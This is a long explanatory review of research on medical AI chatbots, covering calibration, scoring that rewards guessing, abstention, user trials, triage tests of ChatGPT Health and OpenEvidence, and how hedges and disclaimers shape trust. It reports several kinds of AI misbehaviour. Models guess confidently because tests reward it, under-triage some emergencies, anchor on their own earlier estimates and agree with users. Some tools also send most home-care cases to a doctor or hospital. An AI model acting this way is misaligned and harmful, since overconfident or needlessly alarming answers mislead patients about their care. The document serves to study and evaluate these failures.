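PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 67.8%, the highest of ten models. Reasoning models matched or beat medical students on several of the examinations but fell short of senior residents and experienced doctors. They chose extreme changes in likelihood too often. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they also treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

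Developers have since replaced those models, and a newer test found a different weakness. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested eight open models on the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. The models repeatedly estimated each patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours. In detailed tests of one model, Qwen3-8B, adding uninformative details changed the estimate little or not at all. Strong signs of worsening raised it by 45 points on average, but equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26.

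The model also relied heavily on earlier estimates. When Zeng and Zhang raised the previous risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90% and kept the patient's current data the same, the new estimate rose by 26 points. Some influence is reasonable, because an earlier estimate could reflect facts that the latest data omit. But when the prompt included the model's own previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. The model was a weak predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.54, so stronger models may do better.

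In a long conversation with a chatbot, the first guess stays in the text the model uses to generate every later answer. If a user mentions on Friday that the headache has gone, the reply may still lean towards whatever the chatbot suggested on Monday. A quick way to check for this is to ask again in a new conversation, giving all the facts but leaving out the earlier guess.

### Why tests reward guessing

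Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that the way developers score models encourages overconfident answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, and loses no points if it guesses wrong. Under this rule, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it doesn't know. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

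They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The term *pt* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

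OpenAI published results for two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The lower rows of the table show those results with the proposed penalties applied.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52 | 1 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a 50% target | −4 | −51 |
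| Score with a 75% target | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, though it made almost three times as many errors. Any penalty that reflects the harm of a wrong answer reverses the ranking. A model told about the penalty might also have declined more questions.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent rule, points out that a stated target creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of success. Training one model to follow every target has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier failed attempt, which its researchers blamed on the noise from training on many targets at once. Others have argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk, but Kalai and colleagues think one model could be best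 at every target if the instructions state the target.

The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. Telling someone with a stroke to rest is far worse than sending someone with a migraine to hospital, and a single value of *t* cannot reflect that difference. Kalai and colleagues accept this but consider it impractical to match penalties to the real harm in each case.

### What abstention costs

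With a 50% or 75% target, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would score zero and beat both OpenAI models, but it would be useless. *Abstention*, which means declining to answer or passing the case on, cannot prevent errors without also withholding some correct answers.

The invented chatbot's 100 answers show how much can be lost this way. Suppose its developers want it to answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right, so they deduct 3 points for each error.

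| Policy | Answered | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 72 | 28 | −12 |
| Answer when stated confidence exceeds 75% | 80 | 61 | 19 | 4 |
| Answer when corrected confidence exceeds 75% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The last policy scores best and avoids 18 errors, but it also withholds 32 correct answers and gives half the users no answer. Better calibration improved the score here by showing that the middle group was only 70% reliable. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers would improve it more, because the chatbot could then withhold mostly wrong ones.

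Zeng and Zhang ran into the same trade-off when they tried to make risk estimates more reliable. Their method kept a revised estimate only when objective breathing measurements supported the change. The revisions it kept were more reliable but fewer.

If a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, the harm is unlikely to be spread evenly. Models tend to be least certain about rare diseases, unusual symptoms and groups of people who seldom appear in their training data. Some of the patients affected also have the most trouble getting a correct diagnosis from doctors, and a rule that looks cautious on average could leave them without an answer most often.

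Besides answering or refusing, a chatbot can signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out doubtful details or asking questions, as Kalai and colleagues mention. Telling the man with the headache "I don't know" is accurate but doesn't help him. The chatbot would do better to decline to name a cause, ask whether the pain began suddenly or followed a blow to the head, and explain that a sudden, severe headache needs urgent care.

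## How people fare with AI health answers

Advice to seek urgent care for a sudden headache helps only if the user mentions that the pain came on suddenly, then notices and follows the advice. A model's accuracy on a case with all the relevant details therefore doesn't measure how well people fare when they use it.

### A trial that measured both

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured both quantities on the same cases. The Oxford team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and answered as if they were the patient. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance.

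The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

Doctors supplied the reference standard. Three of them revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from their combined list.

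| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Chatbot names one during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | 48% at most |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about the same |

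The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which is where the 48% comes from. Across all groups, 43% of answers about the level of care were correct, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people were better at naming a condition with online searches or their own judgment than with chatbots. The chatbots made no clear difference to decisions about where to go for care, which matter more to a sick person. A summary of the trial concludes more broadly than these results support that people are better off with searches or their own judgment.

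The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between the models' performance alone and their users' performance. A list of conditions counted as correct if it contained one match, and wrong entries weren't penalized. This favored long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. On the question about level of care, which allowed only one answer, GPT-4o's users scored at least 20 points below GPT-4o alone, compared with at least 60 points below on conditions.

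### Where the answer got lost

With GPT-4o, roughly half of the loss happened before the chatbot had named a relevant condition, and the rest afterwards. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out important facts, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

One participant, who was given the gallstones scenario and used Command R+, didn't mention where the pain was, how severe it was or how often it came. These details could have pointed to gallstones, and a doctor would have asked about them. Someone with real gallstones would know where it hurt, but might not realise that the location mattered.

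Two other participants, both using GPT-4o, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had started suddenly. That person was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The sudden onset was a real clue to bleeding around the brain, although Bean and colleagues treat the different advice as inconsistency because the messages were so similar. The chatbot could have uncovered the missing detail by asking the second person a single question.

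Participants also struggled to use correct suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The usual tests would have missed these problems. The models scored above 80% on some sets of medical exam questions about the same conditions, while their users scored below 20% on the study's scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, prompted to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

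The trial ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will help real users or merely widen the gap between what the model can do alone and what people get from it.

### Two illnesses behind the 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its service for consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its *triage*, or how it sorted cases by urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood test results.

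They put each of these 60 written cases, or vignettes, to the tool under 16 conditions, which made 960 responses. The conditions combined the patient's race (Black or white), gender, a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms, and an obstacle to getting care. The prompt demanded one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). Half the vignettes had a single correct letter:

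| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The last row is the source of two widely quoted figures. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in 31 of 64 responses (48%) and *under-triaged* the patient in the other 33 (52%), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Ramaswamy and colleagues write in their abstract that the worst failures were in "non-urgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". Those percentages are the shares that the tool got right, although they look like failure rates.

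All 64 responses concerned just two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, the tool missed none in 128 responses. Pooling all six illnesses gives a miss rate of 17%. Both this rate and the original 52% depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers chose to include, so neither is the chance that ChatGPT Health will miss a real emergency. A reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper also pointed out that the 16 test conditions mostly left the advice unchanged, so the 960 responses provide much less evidence than 960 independent ones would.

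In some of the missed cases, ChatGPT Health interpreted the patient's condition largely correctly but still recommended waiting. A 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes had blood results that met the criteria for ketoacidosis. The tool wrote that the pattern fitted "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It gave the same advice to a 36-year-old who was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times, even though it described the asthma attack as "unstable". All five of the missed ketoacidosis responses came from the version of the case that included blood results. Some of those results were normal, and the tool called them reassuring.

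In vignettes with two acceptable levels of urgency, the tool departed from its usual answer in 32 of 240 responses with the remark that played down the symptoms and 8 of 240 without it. Those totals give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The higher odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same case. It doesn't mean that the remark made less urgent advice 11.7 times as likely, because it counts changes in either direction, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Where a vignette had one correct answer, the remark had no significant effect on under-triage.

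### OpenAI's objection and a re-run

Riddle reports that OpenAI replied that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that in real conversations, follow-up questions from the user or the chatbot can change the assessment of risk. The prompt did rule out such questions, because it required the tool to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for clarification. When reviewers made similar criticisms, Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their cases were complete and well organised, so the tool was unlikely to do better with the messages people really write.

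Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this dispute. They ran the same 60 vignettes on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied both the wording and the form of the answer. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the results were:

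| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |

Letting the models answer in their own words therefore made them look worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues reported that natural wording improved triage, but they later withdrew that as a general claim.

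The 50% figure makes the free-text answers look less safe than they were. In the ketoacidosis case without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. Two AI judges gave each answer a letter based on its main recommendation. Every answer they marked as under-triage got a C, which officially means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although these answers called for care the same day.

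Across all the vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient. Each test ended after one answer, so nobody replied. The re-run shows that the form of the answer strongly affects the score, but it did not test the conversation that OpenAI described. A conditional plan also works only if the user reads all of it, takes the measurement and acts on the result. The Oxford participants often left out of their answers even the names of conditions mentioned in the conversation.

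Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a physician audit a sample of the answers. This physician disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to an emergency department. Three physicians had set the original standard using published guidelines, so one physician's disagreement doesn't overturn it. Still, most of the 52% depends on the judgment that this patient needed emergency care.

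ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user may be suicidal, but it did so inconsistently. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal test results. Across seven such scenarios in two versions each, the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. The tool's advice on urgency was better. In the psychiatric cases with one correct urgency level, it gave that level 81% of the time and understated the urgency in only one response in 64. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) similarly describes high sensitivity to emergencies and a tendency to overstate urgency.

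### The price of caution

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the Mount Sinai prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that retrieves medical sources before it answers. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. All of OpenEvidence's misses came from vignettes without measurements, and remarks that played down the symptoms did not affect its advice.

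OpenEvidence gave overly urgent advice in 68.0% of the cases suited to home care, only slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 64.8%, so it wasn't catching emergencies by sending everyone to hospital. The 68.0% excludes 65 of the 960 responses, in which OpenEvidence declined to choose a level of urgency. All 65 were for non-urgent cases without measurements.

Both tools therefore recommended a doctor or hospital to about two-thirds of people who could have stayed at home. A doctor who uses OpenEvidence can overrule it. Someone who asks ChatGPT because they can't afford an appointment may have to choose between paying for a visit they don't need and ignoring the advice. If they ignore it and recover, they may take the next warning less seriously.

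### Whether people can spot a bad answer

Errors would do less harm if users recognised them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran experiments to test whether they do. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, which the researchers then sorted into high and low accuracy.

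They recruited 100 members of the public for each of three experiments. In one, participants had to say whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In another, they rated the answers without being told who wrote them:

| | Doctor's answer | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who called it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
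| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Likelihood of following the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants failed to mark down the low-accuracy AI answers, rating them about as highly as the doctors' answers. The small differences in the AI's favour were not statistically significant, so the results do not show that participants preferred its answers.

Physicians rated each answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and three ratings of "maybe" were enough to label an answer "low accuracy". They also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the answers that the public supposedly overtrusted may therefore have been reasonable.

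The participants were also imagining someone else's problem, and they reported what they would do rather than doing it. Their difficulty is still understandable, because a person who knew enough to see that an answer about a pacemaker was wrong would have had less reason to ask. The experiment can't show whether overtrust has since grown or shrunk, because GPT-3's answers were short and plain by current standards, and newer models make fewer errors but write more persuasively.

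### From test cases to real illness

The harm from a triage error depends on who asks and what they would have done otherwise. Another reviewer of the Mount Sinai study argued that most people's questions are not urgent, and that in a true emergency people are more likely to phone for an ambulance than to consult ChatGPT. If so, triage errors may lead to needless visits more often than to missed emergencies. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but a person with a tight chest may still use it to decide whether to go to hospital.

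The Mount Sinai test had no human comparison, so it could not show whether the advice left people worse off than they would have been without it. Being told to wait two days could kill someone who was about to leave for the hospital, but it makes no difference to someone who would have waited anyway. The Oxford trial did have a control group, but none of its participants were in pain or afraid, and they received £2.25 whether or not they chose well. Real patients can also notice that a pain is getting worse, ask the chatbot again an hour later or show a rash to their partner.

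Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing models with scripted patients, whose answers to likely questions are written in advance. This would show whether a model asks where a pain is and uses the reply, but not whether a frightened person understands the advice. The Oxford results are a reason not to replace real patients with simulated ones.

*SymptomAI* (2026) describes a much larger randomised trial, in which 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed symptoms with one of five versions of an AI system. Its main hypothesis is that a system prompted to ask follow-up questions will include the right diagnosis among its top five more often than one that lets the user lead. Such questions could elicit the facts missing from the gallstones conversation, but the trial still measures only the quality of the system's list. To learn whether users benefit, researchers would also have to follow them and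 find out whether people with gallstones who used the system reached a doctor sooner than those who searched the web.

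## Ways to show uncertainty, and whether they work

People who use a chatbot need a way to tell which of its answers to trust. Trusting all of them less isn't enough, because someone who ignores every answer loses the correct ones too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured what people lose by trusting wrong answers and by ignoring correct ones. They asked 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and gave most participants answers from an AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

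| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without the AI | 78% | 65% |
| People with the AI, no warnings | 89% | 33% |

The AI raised people's accuracy by about 11 points when it was right and lowered it by about 32 when it was wrong. A good warning would reduce the loss without reducing the gain. A warning that only discouraged people from using the AI would return their accuracy to the level in the top row.

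### Disclaimers

The simplest warning is a disclaimer such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice". *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each. It counted only explicit disclaimers, so advice to see a doctor did not qualify.

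The share of answers to written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4%, then 7.5%, then 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the later figures are averages that depend on which models the researchers included. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers.

For images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match its results for each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, included a disclaimer for 69% of chest X-rays and about 27% of mammograms. The average rate for all four models works out to about 10%.

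A newer count, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), covers only mental health. It found a disclaimer in 11% of 35,055 answers from 41 models. This does not necessarily mean that disclaimers have become more common again, because mental health questions also drew more of them than most other subjects in the earlier count. A few models account for most of the disclaimers. Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91% of its answers, while 21 models did so in fewer than 2%.

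Advice to consult a professional was far more common. It appeared in 95% of answers to messages written as if by a patient or relative, according to the AI judge that scored them. (Human coders were somewhat stricter than the judge.)

Advice that appears in nearly every answer can't help a reader tell which answers need checking. Its likelihood ratio, the measure used for the smartwatch notice, is close to 1 because the advice appears about as often with right answers as with wrong ones. It may still be useful as a general reminder, or prompt someone to book an appointment they had been putting off.

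There is little direct evidence on whether generic warnings work. In an exploratory survey of 52 people, Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that moving or emphasising a disclaimer had no significant effect. But the measure was poor, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for those who saw a banner at the top. One respondent said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

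### Explaining the risks

Zhou and colleagues tested a much fuller warning on 500 American adults. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below the chat. The other four groups first went through a series of cards, each with a risk, an example of a bad answer to a health question and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Two groups got cards about general risks and two got cards about risks specific to health. One group in each pair also read about how language models work. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations.

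Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among those who had not, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards reduced trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their confidence ratings averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

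The effects also depended on what people already knew. Among those who saw only the short line, people who did worst on a two-question quiz about AI trusted chatbots most and felt most confident about when to use them. The cards reduced their trust the most. Only people who did well on the quiz became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, while people who dislike analytical thinking became less confident.

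Losing confidence may be an improvement for someone who was too sure. Zhou and colleagues measured how people felt about their decisions, not whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Their experiment therefore shows that a detailed warning can lower trust, but not whether it helps people judge when to rely on the AI.

The cards' effect also depended on the task. They shifted people's preferences from chatbots towards web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition. For emotional companionship, people preferred chatbots whether or not they had seen the cards, perhaps because they don't care much about factual errors when they want company.

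### Hedges, and what they cost

Unlike a general warning, a hedge can apply to a single answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one group saw "I'm not sure, but it seems" or similar words at the start of half the AI's answers. Compared with people who saw no hedges, this group agreed with the AI less often (75% against 81%) and answered more questions correctly (73% against 64%). Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI scored 74%, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

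The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to look for information elsewhere. Participants reported using their own internet search for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one.

Random hedges also put people off correct answers. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. When it was wrong, the hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the average change is:

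8.4 × (1 − a) − 3.0 × a

This is positive only when *a* is below 8.4 / 11.4, or about 74%. The inputs are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, so the threshold is only approximate. But if a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, hedging its answers at random would probably do more harm than good.

The choice of words has a surprisingly large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable*, another experiment from 2024, recorded how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives these figures, among others:

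| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few writers would expect a 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure". The exact gap is uncertain because all the shares are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Even so, a developer who picks phrases by intuition could easily convey much more or less confidence than intended.

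In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied hedges that match a model's internal confidence. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5 and other models of that period and estimated how likely each was to be right. With the models' normal explanations, these estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing), while the models' internal confidence separated them better (0.75 to 0.78). When the wording matched that confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"), people's estimates became better calibrated and separated right from wrong more clearly.

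Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A person who learns that an answer about a drug dose is doubtful still doesn't know the correct dose. Kim's participants could look things up, which may be why hedges improved their answers.

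### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. A third version gave only the answer and a hedge. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to matter.

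*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their decisions, and others in which citations raised trust even when they supported the claim poorly. A link helps if the reader opens it and finds the claim there. In Kim's experiment, some people seem to have read only the link's title. One wrote that if the title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

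### Percentages and highlighted words

Percentages haven't reliably led to better decisions, though they look more exact than hedges. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on words that the model had been less likely to choose.

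None of the three displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, for wrong answers as well as right ones. This may be because the highlighting marks improbable words, which are a poor guide to false claims. It could also make the unmarked words seem reliable.

The diagram had a different drawback, because people who saw it checked answers less. They opened a linked source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% among people shown no uncertainty, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. If so, it gave them a reason to stop checking without improving their answers.

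People also disagree about what a percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight young Americans about designs for showing an AI's confidence. Some took 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

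In the same project, an experiment with 5,151 people compared percentages, labels, confident or hesitant wording, and information about sources. These had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever display they saw. The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether any display would have led people to act more wisely.

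### Frequencies, ranges and ranked lists

A *natural frequency* avoids some of this confusion by giving a count. In a group where 5% of people have high blood pressure, the smartwatch notice would read "21 of 97 such alerts are right". The reader can see that most alerts are false and that the figure describes alerts, not the quality of the chatbot's writing. The notice must still name the group, because the figure depends on the base rate.

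Zhou and colleagues note that specialists in health communication recommend natural frequencies, but doubt that they can work for chatbots, because people can ask a chatbot anything and nobody has a reliable count of how often a given question leads to harm. That objection applies to the chatbot's own reliability, but when someone asks about a test that researchers have already evaluated, the chatbot can instead report how often that test has been right or wrong.

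Ranges suit forecasts and other quantities. The couple saving for retirement, whose plan allowed withdrawals of $400,245 a year, would learn more from "about $277,000 if your savings earn 5% before you retire, or $400,000 if they earn 7%". The real figure could still fall outside these two scenarios.

When someone asks what is causing a symptom, a ranked list of possible causes is usually more useful, especially if it includes a fact or test that would tell them apart. "Probably a virus, possibly low iron" conveys some doubt, and adding "a blood test would show whether your iron is low" gives the person a way to reduce it.

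### Where to put the doubt

The claims in one answer can deserve very different levels of confidence, so it is hard to tell which ones a single hedge at the top or bottom covers. For example, a chatbot may quote a blood result exactly, list well-established causes, and guess which one applies. If the hedge is beside the guess, the reader can still rely on the rest. This argument is mostly logical, because Villavicencio and colleagues tested whole answers, reasoning steps and single words, but not ordinary sentences hedged only where needed. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

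An AI should also tell the user what information is missing. If it says "You haven't said whether you take any medicines", the user knows what to add, which they wouldn't learn from "this may not apply to you".

Software can also ask for the user's own view before showing the answer. Researchers call such methods *cognitive forcing* because they make people think before they can accept a suggestion. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that cognitive forcing may curb overreliance but takes more effort. A person who has written "I think it's the new tablets" can compare that guess with the chatbot's explanation. The software should probably keep the guess out of the model's prompt at first, since models tend to agree with their users.

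Asking users for facts or preferences can make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock, with an AI assistant. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The assistant gave each person three answers, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief. For instance, an answer might respect someone's wish to have the lock fitted for them but miss the one-week deadline.

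People who had answered questions were more satisfied. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, but they spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept errors in parts of the decision that the questions had covered, apparently because the questions persuaded people that the assistant had dealt with those parts.

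None of these choices involved health, where leaving out a question can do far more harm. The person with the sudden headache in the Oxford trial needed to be asked about it. But after asking, a chatbot should list the facts its answer depends on so that the user can check them. Users will still miss many errors. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error.

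### One lab result in three formats

Suppose a tired 40-year-old woman pastes her blood test results into a chatbot. Her level of TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland, is 5.8, above the laboratory's upper limit of 4.0. The chatbot replies, "Your thyroid is underactive, which explains your tiredness." Here are three ways to rewrite that answer. The frequency in the second is invented.

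| Format | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | "Your thyroid may be underactive, which could explain your tiredness." |
| Natural frequency | "Of 100 people with a first result like yours, about 60 still have a raised level when they repeat the test." |
| Ranked alternatives | "Your TSH is slightly high. The likeliest reason is a mildly underactive thyroid, and the next is a temporary rise, for example after an illness. Repeating the test in two to three months, with a free T4 test, would help tell them apart. This result alone can't show why you are tired. Have you been ill recently, and do you take lithium or amiodarone? If you are or could be pregnant, contact your doctor now instead of waiting." |

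The first version is short and easy to read, but it doesn't show how much doubt there is or what to do about it. It also presents the thyroid problem and the cause of the tiredness as equally likely, when the blood test is much better evidence about the thyroid problem.

The second wording shows how large the doubt is and gives her a reason to repeat the test. But it depends on a good figure from people like her, and it leaves out her tiredness. A chatbot that made up the number would be worse than one that said "may".

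The third is the most useful for deciding what to do next. It separates the result from its possible causes, names a test that could distinguish them and asks for facts that would change the advice. It is also by far the longest, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that length alone could make it more convincing. Putting the pregnancy warning first and shortening the rest would help. If a reliable frequency exists, the chatbot could add it next to the advice to repeat the test.

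### Hedging everything, and urgent advice

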